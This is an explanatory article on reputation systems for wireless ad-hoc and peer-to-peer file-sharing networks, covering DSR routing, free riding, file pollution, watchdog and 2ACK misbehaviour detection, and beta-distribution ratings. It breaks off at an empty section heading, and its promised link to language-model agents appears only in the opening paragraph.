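# Reputation systems for ad-hoc and peer-to-peer networks, and what they offer groups of language-model agents

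## Networks that depend on their members, and how members fail

A reputation system lets the members of a group record how other members have behaved and use that record to decide whom to rely on. Most people know one from eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other and the company stores the ratings. Some computer networks have no central company. Their members run the network on their own machines, and each has to judge the others from its own experience and from others' reports. Around the year 2000, engineers began to design reputation systems for two kinds of network like this, wireless networks without base stations and file-sharing networks on the Internet. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed similar systems for groups of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks and can pass work and messages to one another.

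### Relaying packets for others

An ad-hoc network is a wireless network without fixed infrastructure such as base stations or cables. Its members, called nodes, are ordinary devices such as laptops, and each one relays traffic for the others. *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) lists situations that call for one: a battlefield where a base station would be too vulnerable, a disaster that has destroyed the local infrastructure, or an expedition or conference too short to justify installing any.

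Radio range is short, so a packet often needs several hops. Suppose four nodes, S, A, B and D, are in a line, and each is within range only of its immediate neighbours. For data to get from the source, S, to the destination, D, A must pass it to B and B must pass it to D.

S must first find this path. One widely studied method is Dynamic Source Routing, or DSR, which *The Dynamic Source Routing Protocol (DSR) for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Johnson, Hu and Maltz, 2007) specifies for networks of up to about two hundred nodes. S broadcasts a route request that names D. A adds its own address to the request and broadcasts it again, and B does the same. The copy that reaches D therefore contains the list S, A, B, which D returns to S in a route reply. S then writes the complete path into the header of every packet for D. This is called source routing because the sender fixes the whole route and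 the relays follow it, whereas in hop-by-hop routing each relay picks the next one. Requests can reach D along different paths, so S may learn several routes and choose among them. Because S has the addresses of all the relays, it can also avoid a particular one, and many early reputation systems for ad-hoc networks rely on this. Researchers can still simulate DSR with the network simulator ns-3, whose manual documents a model based on the 2007 specification (*Dynamic Source Routing (DSR)*).

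DSR also has a procedure for routes that stop working. Each node that transmits a packet checks only its own next link, so S checks the link to A, A the link to B, and B the link to D. If A gets no acknowledgement from B after several attempts, A sends a route error back to S, and S switches to another route or searches for a new one. This works well when a node moves out of range, but poorly when a node stays in range and doesn't forward packets. In many wireless networks B's radio acknowledges a packet on arrival, before B has relayed it, so if B then discards the packet, A sends no route error. Johnson and colleagues explicitly assume that every node is willing to forward packets for others and takes part "in good faith". Marti and colleagues found the same assumption across the ad-hoc routing protocols of the time, which detected at most whether the receiver's network interface was accepting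 packets.

### Sharing files without a central server

*Reputation Systems for Self-Organized Networks*, by Buchegger, Mundinger and Le Boudec, defines a peer-to-peer network as one whose participants have equivalent capabilities and responsibilities. Ad-hoc networks fit this definition, but "peer-to-peer" usually refers to networks that run over the Internet, and their best-known use has been file sharing. Gnutella, an early example, had no central index. A user's computer, the peer, sent a query to its neighbours, which passed it on for a limited number of hops. Any peer with a matching file sent an answer back along the same path, and the searcher then downloaded the file directly from one of the peers that had answered.

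A peer-to-peer network holds only the files its peers share, and most of Gnutella's peers shared none. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, modified a Gnutella program to log the messages passing through it and ran it for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. These messages included peers' routine announcements of how many files they shared. Of 33,335 peers, 22,084 (66%) shared no files. Allowing for peers behind firewalls, whose files some others could not fetch, raised the figure to nearly 70%. The top 1% of peers offered 37% of all the files. Many peers that shared files also contributed little. Of 11,585 peers that did share files, 63% never answered a query in the log, most likely because nobody wanted what they had, while the top 1% gave nearly half of all answers.

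Gnutella concealed which peer had sent a query, so Adar and Huberman could measure what peers shared but not what they downloaded, and some of the peers that shared nothing may have downloaded little. The finding that a few peers did much of the sharing is firmer. Those peers can serve only a limited number of downloads at once, and a network that relies on them in effect has central servers, which a lawsuit or an attack could remove.

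Adar and Huberman thought free riding could make Gnutella collapse, and later studies disagree about what happened. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005) repeated their analysis and reported that the network's overall performance was deteriorating, but other measurements from the period found much less free riding than before. A modelling study, *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks*, concluded that such networks can operate effectively even with a good deal of free riding. That seems right for file sharing, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a minority of contributors can sustain the network if they have enough capacity. An ad-hoc network can tolerate less free riding, because only the nodes that happen to be between a packet's source and its destination can carry it.

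Peers that serve false files waste downloads and make every remaining source suspect, whereas free riders leave a searcher with fewer sources to choose from. One way to fight the sharing of copyrighted music was to flood a network with corrupted copies. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) measured this practice on KaZaA, then the most popular file-sharing system. Users could not tell a corrupted copy from a good one before downloading it, and many then left the bad copy in their shared folders, so peers with no ill intent spread it to others. In the spring of 2005, as many as half the copies of popular titles on the network that KaZaA used were corrupt.

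### Selfish, malicious, overloaded and broken

Marti and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a node may agree to forward packets and then fail to do so. An overloaded node lacks the processor time, buffer space or bandwidth. A selfish node can forward packets but saves its battery and bandwidth for its own traffic, which it still relies on others to carry. A malicious node drops packets to deny service to others. A broken node has a fault, such as a software bug, that prevents it from forwarding. "Selfish" and "malicious" really describe the people who configured the device. The same categories fit file sharing reasonably well. A free rider is selfish, a deliberate polluter is malicious, and a user who unknowingly passes on a corrupted song is closest to a broken node.

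Misbehaviour covers all of these, since it means any failure to do what the protocol asks, whatever the cause, and implies no blame. The plainest form is dropping packets. Buchegger and Le Boudec, in *Self-Policing Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks by Reputation Systems*, add modifying packets, fabricating false ones and misbehaviour in timing. If node B drops a packet, its neighbour A cannot tell from that one event whether B's owner is saving power or B's buffer is full. The cause hardly matters for getting the next packet through, but it matters more for what happens afterwards, since an overloaded node recovers when traffic falls and an engineer can repair a broken one.

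Buchegger and Le Boudec describe selfishness in terms of game theory. Forwarding a packet uses a node's battery power, bandwidth and processing, and the benefit goes to someone else. A node saves resources by refusing, whatever the other nodes do, so refusal is the dominant strategy. If all nodes follow it, no packet travels more than one hop and everyone is worse off. One remedy is payment. In some schemes, nodes earn a virtual currency called "nuglets" by forwarding packets and spend it when others forward for them. Payment gives selfish nodes a reason to cooperate, but it does nothing about a node whose software has crashed or whose owner wants the network to fail.

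Accepting only relays that prove their identity with a key does not ensure that they will forward packets. The proof shows that a node holds a certain secret, not that it has a charged battery, working software or a free buffer. Marti and colleagues find several faults with forwarding only through nodes that users already trust, such as those of friends or of one army. Someone must distribute the keys, which may be impossible before a disaster. A trusted node can still be overloaded or broken, and an attacker can take it over along with its key. The rule also excludes strangers that would have forwarded packets, and the routes through them. Secure routing protocols, which protect the exchange of route requests and replies, do not ensure forwarding either. As Buchegger and Le Boudec note, they can prevent an attacker from forging a path, but they do not secure the use of a route once the nodes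 have found it.

Identity is still necessary, because a record of behaviour is useful only if it stays attached to the member it describes. A member that can take on false identities can escape its record.

### How much damage misbehaving nodes do

Marti and colleagues simulated the effect of misbehaving nodes. They placed 50 nodes in a flat square of 670 by 670 metres and had them move in straight lines towards random destinations at up to 20 metres per second. Ten steady streams of data ran between pairs of nodes for 200 seconds. A misbehaving node joined routes like any other, adding its address to the requests that passed through it, and then dropped every data packet it received. With no such nodes present, about 95% of packets arrived. With 10 to 40% of the nodes misbehaving, average throughput, the share of sent packets that reach their destination, fell by 16 to 32%, so in the worst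 case roughly two packets in three arrived.

The average understates what some users lose. The extra losses fall only on nodes whose routes run through a dropper, and those nodes lose nearly everything they send. Longer routes are more exposed. If a fraction *m* of the nodes misbehave and they are scattered at random, a path with *k* relays contains none of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*k*. The path from S through A and B to D has two relays, so its chance of being clean is 0.81 when 10% of nodes misbehave and 0.36 when 40% do. With five relays, the chance is only 0.59 even when 10% misbehave. The simulated losses at 40% were milder than the two-relay figure implies, probably because the square was so small that many pairs of nodes needed one relay or none.

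These results cover one kind of failure in its most complete form. A node that drops only some packets does less harm per packet and is harder to notice. The paper calls a 40% share of failing nodes possibly unrealistic and uses it to study conditions more hostile than expected. The lower end of the range is therefore more informative. There, failures in a tenth of the nodes were enough to cut the network's throughput by about a sixth.

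### Observing, rating, sharing and acting

Reputation systems respond to failures without determining their cause. On the path from S to D, A sends a packet to B and uses a component called the watchdog to observe whether B forwards it. A turns a series of these observations into a rating of B. S is out of range of B and can't observe it directly, so A shares what it has seen with S. S then acts, for instance by sending its next packets along a route that avoids B. In a file-sharing network, a peer observes whether a download is sound or corrupt and acts by choosing another peer to download from.

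First-hand evidence is what a node has itself observed, and second-hand evidence is what other nodes report to it about a third node. The chain assumes that past behaviour can be used to predict future behaviour, a premise Buchegger and colleagues state outright. They grant that it fails in some cases, such as sudden breakdown, and count on these being exceptions. The chain also creates ongoing work for nodes, which must listen to transmissions meant for others and maintain a rating for every node of interest. It can deal only with behaviour that someone can observe.

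Nodes that share reports about each other can lie as well as drop packets. If A reports to S that B drops packets, S cannot tell from A's own record as a relay whether A is lying. In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) therefore have each node keep two ratings of every other node of interest. The reputation rating estimates how well the other node performs the network's main task, such as forwarding packets or providing correct files. The trust rating estimates how honestly it reports on third parties. Some earlier systems used one number for both and gave more weight to reports from good forwarders. A node can exploit this to damage a competitor's reputation by forwarding every packet and lying only in its reports. Conversely, a node with a failing battery may forward packets poorly but report honestly.

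Each node holds its own version of both ratings. S and A may rate B differently because they have seen different things, and B's reputation in the network as a whole is the collection of ratings that others hold about it. This distinction between the ratings is more settled than the terms for it. Many authors use "trust" and "reputation" as synonyms, and Marti and colleagues use "trusted nodes" to mean nodes whose owners had a relationship before the network existed. Buchegger and colleagues eventually dropped "trust" as too ambiguous and used "rater reputation" instead. "Trust rating" is still the more convenient term, as long as it refers only to honesty in reporting.

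In their 2004 paper, Buchegger and Le Boudec use "robustness" to mean that false ratings neither condemn a good node nor clear a bad one. More broadly, a network is robust if its well-behaved members can still get their packets or files delivered while other members fail. Accurate ratings help with this but do not guarantee it. If B is the only node that can reach D, S may know for certain that B drops packets and still have no way to deliver one to D. Average throughput is an imperfect measure of robustness in this broader sense, because it includes the packets of misbehaving senders and can hide a few well-behaved nodes that get nothing through.

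## The watchdog and the pathrater

Marti and colleagues proposed two additions to DSR that run on every node. The watchdog detects nodes that fail to forward packets, and the pathrater chooses routes that avoid them. Many later reputation systems for ad-hoc networks used the watchdog as their source of first-hand evidence, so its errors also affect their ratings.

### How the watchdog works

A radio transmission reaches every node in range, including those it isn't addressed to. Suppose a path runs from S through relays A, B and C to D. A cannot reach C directly, but it is within range of B, so when B transmits a packet to C, A can usually hear it too. This requires links that work in both directions and a network interface in promiscuous mode, where it also accepts packets addressed to other nodes.

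When A sends B a packet to forward, A's watchdog does the following:

1. It keeps a copy of the packet in a buffer.
2. It listens to B's transmissions and compares each packet it overhears with the copies in the buffer.
3. If a packet matches, B has forwarded it, and the watchdog deletes the copy.
4. If a copy stays in the buffer beyond a time limit, the watchdog adds one to a tally of B's failures.
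5. If the tally passes a threshold, the watchdog classifies B as misbehaving and sends a message to S that names B.

The watchdog compares packet contents, so it can also detect that B has altered a packet. It cannot do this if the nodes encrypt each link separately, because the packet then looks different after every hop.

A also has to know where B should send the packet, so the watchdog works best with source routing. With DSR, A can read the route in the packet's header and check that B addressed the packet to C. With hop-by-hop routing, A wouldn't notice if B addressed the packet to a nonexistent node.

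Designers have chosen very different time limits. Bansal and Baker's OCEAN system, described in *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks*, waits one millisecond by default. *TEDS* (2017), a design for wireless mesh networks, waits two seconds to reduce false accusations caused by collisions. A short limit penalises nodes that are waiting for a free channel, while a long one needs a larger buffer and delays detection. After two seconds, the TEDS watchdog records that the neighbour dropped the packet maliciously. The evidence doesn't justify this, because A may have failed to hear the transmission.

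### Six blind spots

Marti and colleagues list six conditions in which the watchdog can miss misbehaviour. Some can also lead it to wrongly flag a well-behaved node.

The first is an ambiguous collision. Two transmissions that reach a radio at the same time can garble each other. If S sends A a new packet just as B forwards an old one to C, the two collide at A. A then cannot tell whether B's transmission was part of the collision or B dropped the packet and the noise came from elsewhere. Because one unheard packet is weak evidence, the watchdog flags a node only after repeated failures.

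Collisions become a bigger problem as traffic grows. Liang and Vaidya (2009), in *When WatchDog Meets Coding*, calculate the effect for a separate watchdog node located between two streams of traffic, each with one source and one relay. Each of these four nodes transmits in any given time slot with probability α. To check a packet, the watchdog must hear it from both the source and the relay. The other stream's two nodes must be silent during both transmissions, and the packet's source must also be silent while the relay transmits. The watchdog can therefore compare the two copies of a successfully sent packet with probability (1 − α)^5, which is 59% when α is 0.1 and 33% when α is 0.2. A node that watches its own next hop does better because it already has the original packet and needs to hear only the forwarded copy.

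Liang and Vaidya partly compensate for this when the threat is tampering. The source adds an error-detecting code to each block of packets, so a relay must alter several packets in a block to fool the destination. If the watchdog can check a third of packets and a relay alters ten, the chance that the watchdog misses all ten is about 2%.

A collision can also happen at C, the receiver. A hears B transmit and deletes its copy of the packet, but C never gets it. B should then resend the packet, but a selfish B can save power by not resending, and A will not detect this. A malicious B could cause the collision deliberately by waiting to forward the packet until C is transmitting. Marti and colleagues expect this to be rare, because it uses B's battery power and B gains nothing from it except the damage.

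B can also cheat by limiting its transmission power so that its signal reaches A but not C. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2007), in *An Acknowledgment-Based Approach for the Detection of Routing Misbehavior in MANETs* (mobile ad-hoc networks), note that this works only if A is closer to B than C is. They add that if C is very close, a well-behaved B may transmit at low power to save energy, in which case A hears nothing and falsely accuses B.

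The observer, A, can make a false misbehaviour report by claiming that B drops packets when B forwards them all. Marti and colleagues argue that S would detect the lie because D's acknowledgements travel back through A, so S would receive replies to packets that B had supposedly dropped. If A suppressed the acknowledgements, B would notice and report A to D. This defence works only for traffic that D acknowledges, and only if S compares the reports with the replies. The simulation did not test it, because the misbehaving nodes dropped packets but did not lie. Liang and Vaidya concede that an accusation in their scheme shows only that either the watchdog or the relay is at fault, and that additional watchdogs may be needed to determine which.

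Two nodes can also collude. B forwards every packet to C, C drops them, and B doesn't report the drops. A sees B behave correctly but is too far away to observe C. One remedy is to forbid routes with two untrusted nodes in a row, but then the network needs some nodes that are trusted in advance, which brings the difficulties of distributing keys. Marti and colleagues consider only nodes that act alone.

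The last blind spot is partial dropping, in which a node drops packets at a rate just below the threshold. The watchdog still forces such a node to forward some minimum share. Under OCEAN's default settings, for example, an observer adds 1 to a neighbour's rating for each forwarded packet, subtracts 2 for each failure, and classifies the neighbour as faulty if the rating falls below −40. On average, the rating falls only if the neighbour drops more than a third of its packets, so a node that drops a quarter can continue indefinitely with little risk.

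### How the pathrater chooses a route

The watchdog's message tells S which node to avoid. The pathrater combines this information with S's own experience of which links are reliable. It keeps a rating of every node that S knows about, according to these rules:

| Situation | Rating |
|---|---|
| The node itself | Always 1.0 |
| A newly discovered node | 0.5 |
| A node on a path in active use | Plus 0.01 every 200 milliseconds, up to 0.8 |
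| A node that becomes unreachable because a link breaks | Minus 0.05, down to 0.0 |
| A node on no path in active use | No change |
| A node that a watchdog suspects | −100 |

A path's score is the mean of its nodes' ratings. S uses the path with the highest score, whereas plain DSR uses the shortest path it knows.

Suppose S knows two paths to D, one through A and B and one through E, F and G, and has no experience with any of these nodes. The shorter path scores (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625, and the longer one (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. S chooses the shorter path, as plain DSR would. The difference comes entirely from S's rating of itself, which raises the mean more when the path has fewer nodes.

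The ratings that nodes gain through use can reverse this choice. On an active path, a node's rating takes 30 increments, or six seconds, to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If S has used the longer path for six seconds, E, F, G and D are all rated 0.8, and the path scores 0.84. The shorter path scores only 0.7, because A and B are still at 0.5, so S stays with the longer one.

Now suppose S is using the shorter path, with all ratings at their starting values, and A's watchdog reports B. The path's score drops to (1.0 + 0.5 − 100 + 0.5) / 4 = −24.5. Even if every other node had the maximum rating, a path with one suspect would need at least 126 nodes to have a positive score, so in practice a negative score always means that the path contains a suspect. If every path S knows contains a suspect, an optional feature called Send Route Request makes S search for new routes.

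Marti and colleagues recommend letting a suspected node's rating recover slowly or resetting it after a long time, since the accusation may be wrong. They left this out of their simulation because the runs were too short. The pathrater does not punish nodes that drop packets. Bansal and Baker point out that routing around these nodes spares them the work of forwarding.

Without the watchdog, broken links are the pathrater's only negative evidence, so it can't detect a node that drops packets. The node's rating even rises as long as S keeps sending packets through it.

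### What the simulation found

Marti and colleagues tested both additions in the 50-node network described earlier. They raised the share of droppers from 0 to 40% in steps of five percentage points, keeping the existing droppers at each step. In one set of runs the nodes moved constantly, and in the other they paused for 60 seconds before and between moves. Each result is an average of eight runs, which combined two patterns of movement with four random selections of droppers.

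With 40% of the nodes dropping packets and all features switched on, the results were as follows:

| | Constant motion | 60-second pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput gain over plain DSR | 27% | 17% |
| Lowest and highest throughput in any run | 75.2%, 88.6% | 73.9%, 95.0% |
| Overhead with plain DSR | 12% | 9% |
| Overhead with all features | 24% | 17% |
| Lowest and highest overhead in any run | 18.9%, 31.3% | 11.0%, 23.5% |

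The throughput gains appear to be relative. In the worst case, plain DSR delivered about 65% of packets. A 27% relative gain brings that to about 82%, which fits the paper's statement that average throughput stayed above 80%. The watchdog and pathrater therefore recovered a little over half of the throughput lost to the droppers. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable, because S loses packets until a watchdog has detected enough failures to make a report.

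The pathrater alone made no significant difference. The watchdog and pathrater together raised throughput by 16% without the extra route requests, which search for new routes when every known route contains a suspected node. Much of the 27% gain with nodes in constant motion therefore came from those requests.

Those searches also caused most of the overhead, which the paper defines as the ratio of routing transmissions to data transmissions, counting each hop separately. A route request causes many transmissions because every node that receives it broadcasts it again, whereas a watchdog's report travels along a single path. The reports added very little overhead, however many droppers there were. This measure leaves out the energy nodes use listening to their neighbours, which matters for battery-powered devices.

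The watchdogs made an average of 111.2 false accusations per run when nodes moved constantly and none misbehaved, or more than one every two seconds across the network. With 60-second pauses, the average was 39.0. Constant motion produced more false accusations than motion with pauses at eight of the nine proportions of packet-dropping nodes tested, which suggests that movement was a major cause. If B leaves A's range after receiving a packet but before forwarding it, A hears nothing and counts a failure.

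To measure the harm from false reports, Marti and colleagues repeated the simulations with a watchdog that made none, and throughput was about the same. They suggest that S may do better without some of the falsely accused nodes, because a node that often moves out of its neighbours' range or is surrounded by constant collisions is a poor relay even if it hasn't misbehaved. They add that false accusations trigger more route requests, which give S a fresher list of routes.

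These explanations are plausible for this network, but they depend on its conditions. An accused node lost some relaying work but could still send its own packets, and S often had other routes because the 50 nodes were in a small square. False accusations would do more harm in a sparse network, or in a system that refused service to suspects. Larger networks are also harder to protect, because their routes are longer. Liu and colleagues simulated 400 nodes in a square of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres, with a radio range of 250 metres. When 10% of the nodes were droppers, 43% of routes contained at least one, and the share rose to 65% when 20% of the nodes were droppers.

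### Acknowledgements from two hops away

The watchdog checks whether B transmitted the packet, but A needs to know whether C received it. In Liu and colleagues' 2ACK scheme, C confirms receipt by sending a short acknowledgement two hops back, through B to A. Every group of three consecutive nodes on the route does the same.

A keeps a list of the packets it has sent through B to C, and counts an acknowledgement as missing if it doesn't arrive within 0.15 seconds. After an observation period of 0.8 seconds, A divides the number of missing acknowledgements by the number of packets sent. If the result is above a threshold, A reports the link from B to C as misbehaving, and the nodes that receive or overhear the report avoid that link. To save traffic, C acknowledges only a fraction of the packets, normally 20%. This means 80% of acknowledgements are missing even when every node behaves well,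 so Liu and colleagues set the threshold higher, at 85%. These settings seem to suit busy links, because one of their simulated streams sends four packets per second, which is only about three in an observation period.

2ACK removes three of the watchdog's blind spots. A no longer has to overhear B's transmission to C, so A doesn't falsely accuse B when B transmits at low power to a nearby C. Collisions at A also matter less, because A only needs to receive an acknowledgement, which the radio protocol resends if it gets lost. If a packet collides at C or is too weak to reach it, C doesn't acknowledge it.

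The acknowledgement travels through B, so B could drop the packet and forge C's reply. Digital signatures would prevent this but require a lot of computation from small devices. Liu and colleagues use a hash chain instead. C starts with a random number and repeatedly applies a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. C gives A the final value, either by briefly raising its transmission power to reach A directly or by sending copies along several paths, in which case A accepts the majority version. C then reveals the earlier values one at a time, in reverse order, with its acknowledgements. A applies the function to each new value and checks that the result equals the previously revealed value. B cannot work out the next value, so it cannot produce a valid acknowledgement. Each acknowledgement also contains a code computed with the next value to be revealed,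 so A can verify the contents once the following acknowledgement reveals that value.

When acknowledgements are missing, A can't tell whether B failed to forward the packets or C refused to confirm them, so 2ACK marks the link between B and C as faulty rather than either node. This protects B if C stays silent to discredit it, and B can still carry traffic over its other links. But it also protects a node that drops packets, because other nodes may have to discover its bad links one by one. According to Liu and colleagues, identifying the node at fault would take agreement among most of its neighbours.

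A can still lie about the link from B to C, although this doesn't free A from forwarding packets. Liu and colleagues also assume that misbehaving nodes do not collude. If B and C did collude, C could acknowledge packets and then discard them without B reporting it.

B can also still drop some packets undetected. If *a* is the fraction of packets that C acknowledges and *r* is the threshold for missing acknowledgements, B escapes detection on average as long as it forwards more than (1 − *r*)/*a* of its packets. With the usual settings this is 0.15/0.2, or 75%, so B can drop almost a quarter. Liu and colleagues also tested a setting with less overhead, in which C acknowledged 5% of packets and the threshold was 98%. Delivery hardly changed, but the droppers in their tests discarded every packet. By the same formula, a node could drop almost 60% of its packets under that setting without being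 reported.

The scheme's main drawback is the additional traffic. In *TWOACK*, Balakrishnan, Deng and Varshney tested an earlier version in which the third node acknowledged every packet. Overhead, measured in bytes, rose from just over 4% with plain DSR to around 7%. With 40% of nodes misbehaving, delivery rose from 70–75% to 85–90%. A variant that confirmed up to five packets with each acknowledgement had an overhead of about 3%, slightly below plain DSR's because more data got through. However, it delivered slightly fewer packets than the full version and was more prone to false alarms.

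Liu and colleagues simulated 2ACK with 50 nodes moving constantly in a 700-by-700-metre square for 800 seconds per run. With 40% of nodes dropping packets, 2ACK delivered more than 90% of packets and plain DSR about 40%. The variant with combined acknowledgements delivered about 85%. A scheme that abandons a whole route when too few packets arrive delivered about 82%, since its next route could include the same dropper. The gain from 2ACK was smaller for traffic that used TCP, the Internet protocol that resends lost data and slows down when acknowledgements stop arriving. On a scale where 1 represents a fixed number of packets, they measured 0.614 with 2ACK and 0.472 without it. With no droppers, false alarms made 2ACK slightly worse than plain DSR, at 0.963 against 0.974.

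These figures do not show how much better 2ACK is than the watchdog, because Liu and colleagues did not include the watchdog in their comparison. The gains in different papers cannot be compared either, because plain DSR performed differently in each. With 40% of nodes misbehaving, it delivered about 40% of packets in the 2ACK simulations, 70–75% in those of Balakrishnan and colleagues and about 65% in those of Marti and colleagues, although the areas and maximum speeds were nearly the same. The case for 2ACK over the watchdog therefore rests mainly on the argument that only C can confirm that it received a packet.

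Later designs tried to reduce this overhead. Djenouri and Badache (2010), in *A gradual solution to detect selfish nodes in mobile ad hoc networks*, attach the two-hop acknowledgements to acknowledgements that the radios already send. *Selective Watchdog Technique for Intrusion Detection in Mobile Ad-Hoc Network* (2014) describes a scheme in which the source first waits for an ordinary acknowledgement from the destination and switches to two-hop acknowledgements only if none arrives. EAACK, an extension of that scheme, also checks for false reports. When one node reports that another dropped a packet, the source checks with the destination over a different route whether the packet arrived.

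## Turning observations into a rating, and how long detection takes

The watchdog counts a node's failures but not its successes, so a node that fails to forward 20 of 10,000 packets has the same tally as one that fails to forward 20 of 20. A rating that counts both outcomes distinguishes these cases and shows how much evidence supports the estimate.

### From yes-or-no observations to an estimate

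Suppose B fails to forward each packet with a fixed probability θ, independently of earlier packets, and A wants to estimate θ. Before observing anything, A treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called the prior. If A then observes *f* failures and *g* successes, the probability of that particular sequence is θ^*f* × (1 − θ)^*g*. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies the prior by this probability. Because the prior is uniform, the result is a curve proportional to the same expression. This curve shows how plausible each value of θ now is, and it is a beta distribution with parameters α = *f* + 1 and β = *g* + 1.

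A therefore needs to store only two counts for B, α and β. Both start at 1. Each failure adds 1 to α, and each success adds 1 to β. The mean of the distribution, α/(α + β), is A's estimate of B's failure rate.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this rating for electronic commerce, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. In its example, a process has produced seven good outcomes and one bad one, so α = 2, β = 8, and the estimated failure rate is 0.2. The observed failure rate is only 0.125, but the prior acts as one extra failure and one extra success, which pulls the estimate towards one half. In their system, a rating can also add a fraction to each count, because a buyer may be only partly satisfied, and a large sale can add more than a small one.

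The total, α + β, shows how certain the estimate is. With counts of 2 and 8, the standard deviation is 0.12. With 20 and 80, the mean is still 0.2, but the standard deviation falls to 0.04. For a stranger, with counts of 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.29, because every failure rate is still equally plausible.

### Fading old observations

A fixed θ is a poor description of a real node, whose battery can run down or whose owner can change its settings. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, therefore reduce the weight of old observations. After each new observation, A updates the counts as follows:

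α := uα + s

β := uβ + (1 − s)

Here s is 1 if A observed a failure and 0 if it observed a success, and u is a fading factor between 0 and 1. An observation that A made *k* observations ago has a weight of u^*k*. As a rule of thumb, Buchegger and Le Boudec set u to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of observations over which they expect a node's behaviour to stay the same. This makes u 0.9 for a span of about 10 observations and 0.999 for about 1,000.

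Fading also limits how certain A can become, because the total count levels off at 1/(1 − u). With u = 0.9 it approaches 10, however long A observes B. With u = 0.5 it stays at 2, the total for a stranger. A neighbour that has forwarded thousands of packets then has a better mean than a stranger, but its next failure carries as much weight as a stranger's would.

Jøsang and Ismail use a similar forgetting factor but do not apply it to the prior, so one extra failure and one extra success always remain in the counts. With a factor of 0.5, their estimated probability of failure approaches 0.75 but never reaches it, even after an endless series of failures. Buchegger and Le Boudec fade the prior too, so with the same factor their estimate for a new node reaches 0.75 after a single failure.

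They also fade both counts at regular intervals when A has nothing to observe, so that a node with a bad record can recover. But multiplying both counts by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged, so B's rating stays the same until A observes something new. Fading only makes each new observation change the rating more. After a long enough silence, the next observation almost entirely determines the rating. Suppose u is 0.9, A fades the counts every 10 seconds, and B has a long record without failures. After a little more than five minutes of silence, a single packet that A doesn't hear B forward would raise B's estimated failure rate above 0.75. Fading both counts towards 1 instead of 0 would avoid this.

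### How many failures it takes

A classifies B as misbehaving when B's estimated failure rate reaches a threshold. Buchegger and Le Boudec say the threshold expresses A's tolerance for misbehaviour, and they use 0.75 in their simulations. They suggest 0.5 for a node that tolerates misbehaviour up to half the time. But a stranger's rating starts at 0.5, and they count a rating equal to the threshold as misbehaviour, so A would classify every stranger as misbehaving.

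Without fading, the estimated failure rate of a new node that drops every packet starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one observation and 3/4 after two. A therefore classifies the node after two packets.

Suppose A has seen B forward 100 packets, which gives α = 1 and β = 101, and B then starts to drop everything. After *n* failures the estimate is (1 + *n*)/(102 + *n*), which reaches 0.75 only when *n* is 302. A therefore has to see about three failures for every earlier success.

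Fading limits the weight of a long good record. The estimate starts close to 0 and is 1 − u^*n* after *n* failures in a row. A classifies B as misbehaving once the estimate reaches 0.75, which happens when u^*n* has fallen to 0.25.

| B's record before it starts to drop everything | Fading factor u | Failures before A classifies B |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fading | 2 |
| 100 successes | No fading | 302 |
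| Long and good | 0.999 | 1,386 |
| Long and good | 0.99 | 138 |
| Long and good | 0.9 | 14 |
| Long and good | 0.5 | 2 |

The delay is about 1.4 times the span *m* for which the designer chose *u*, except when the span is very short. Buchegger and Le Boudec set *u* to 0.999 in their simulations, so a node with a very long good record could have dropped well over a thousand of A's packets before A classified it as misbehaving from its own observations. Their misbehaving nodes misbehaved throughout, so the simulations did not test this case.

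A low fading factor shortens the delay but makes false accusations more likely. With u = 0.5, any two failures in a row bring the estimate to at least 0.75, whatever came before. If collisions make A's watchdog miss one forwarded packet in ten, at random, an honest B will have two such misses in a row after 110 observations on average, which takes less than half a minute at four packets per second. With u = 0.9, A needs 14 misses in a row to condemn a node with a perfect record. Random misses at this rate will almost never produce such a run, but a long burst of interference could, because collisions tend to cluster.

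New nodes are at risk even without fading. If A misses one packet in ten, it will condemn one honest newcomer in a hundred after its first two packets. In a network of 50 honest nodes in which each one rates the other 49, that amounts to about 25 false accusations. The classification uses only the mean, so it treats counts of 3 and 1 the same as counts of 303 and 101. Both give a mean of 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.19 for the first and only 0.02 for the second. Also requiring a minimum number of observations could prevent many of the false accusations, but a newcomer that drops every packet would continue a little longer.

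The threshold also determines how much steady misbehaviour A will accept. A node that always drops 70% of its packets has a long-run estimate of 0.7, so with a long memory A almost never classifies it as misbehaving. With u = 0.9, the estimate rests on fewer observations and fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It is above the threshold roughly a third of the time, so A keeps changing its classification even though the node's behaviour stays the same. Lowering the threshold would catch this node but leave less room for the watchdog's errors.

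### Why first-hand detection is slow

These delays are measured in observations. Their length in seconds depends on how often A sends packets through B, and in a mobile network A may do so rarely or only for a short time.

In Buchegger and Le Boudec's simulations, nodes had a radio range of 250 metres and moved at 10 to 20 metres per second in a one-kilometre square. If A and B pass each other in opposite directions at 15 metres per second each, they are in range for at most 17 seconds. Even if A sends four packets per second through B the whole time, it gets at most about 67 observations. Detecting the node that turned bad after 100 successes would take at least five such meetings.

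Most pairs of nodes meet under less favourable conditions. A node in the middle of this square has about a fifth of the others in range at any time, and it learns only about those that relay its packets. Without reports, each node also has to gather its own evidence from scratch, so B can drop packets from every new neighbour even after its older neighbours have begun to avoid it.

Buchegger and Le Boudec measured detection time as the time until every well-behaved node had classified every misbehaving one. They distinguish between a node that misclassifies another node despite having enough evidence and one that has not met or heard about that other node. A better rating formula can help only in the first case. Nodes that also used reports from other nodes detected misbehaviour significantly faster, and the gain was largest for the slowest detections.

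### Building a good record and exploiting it

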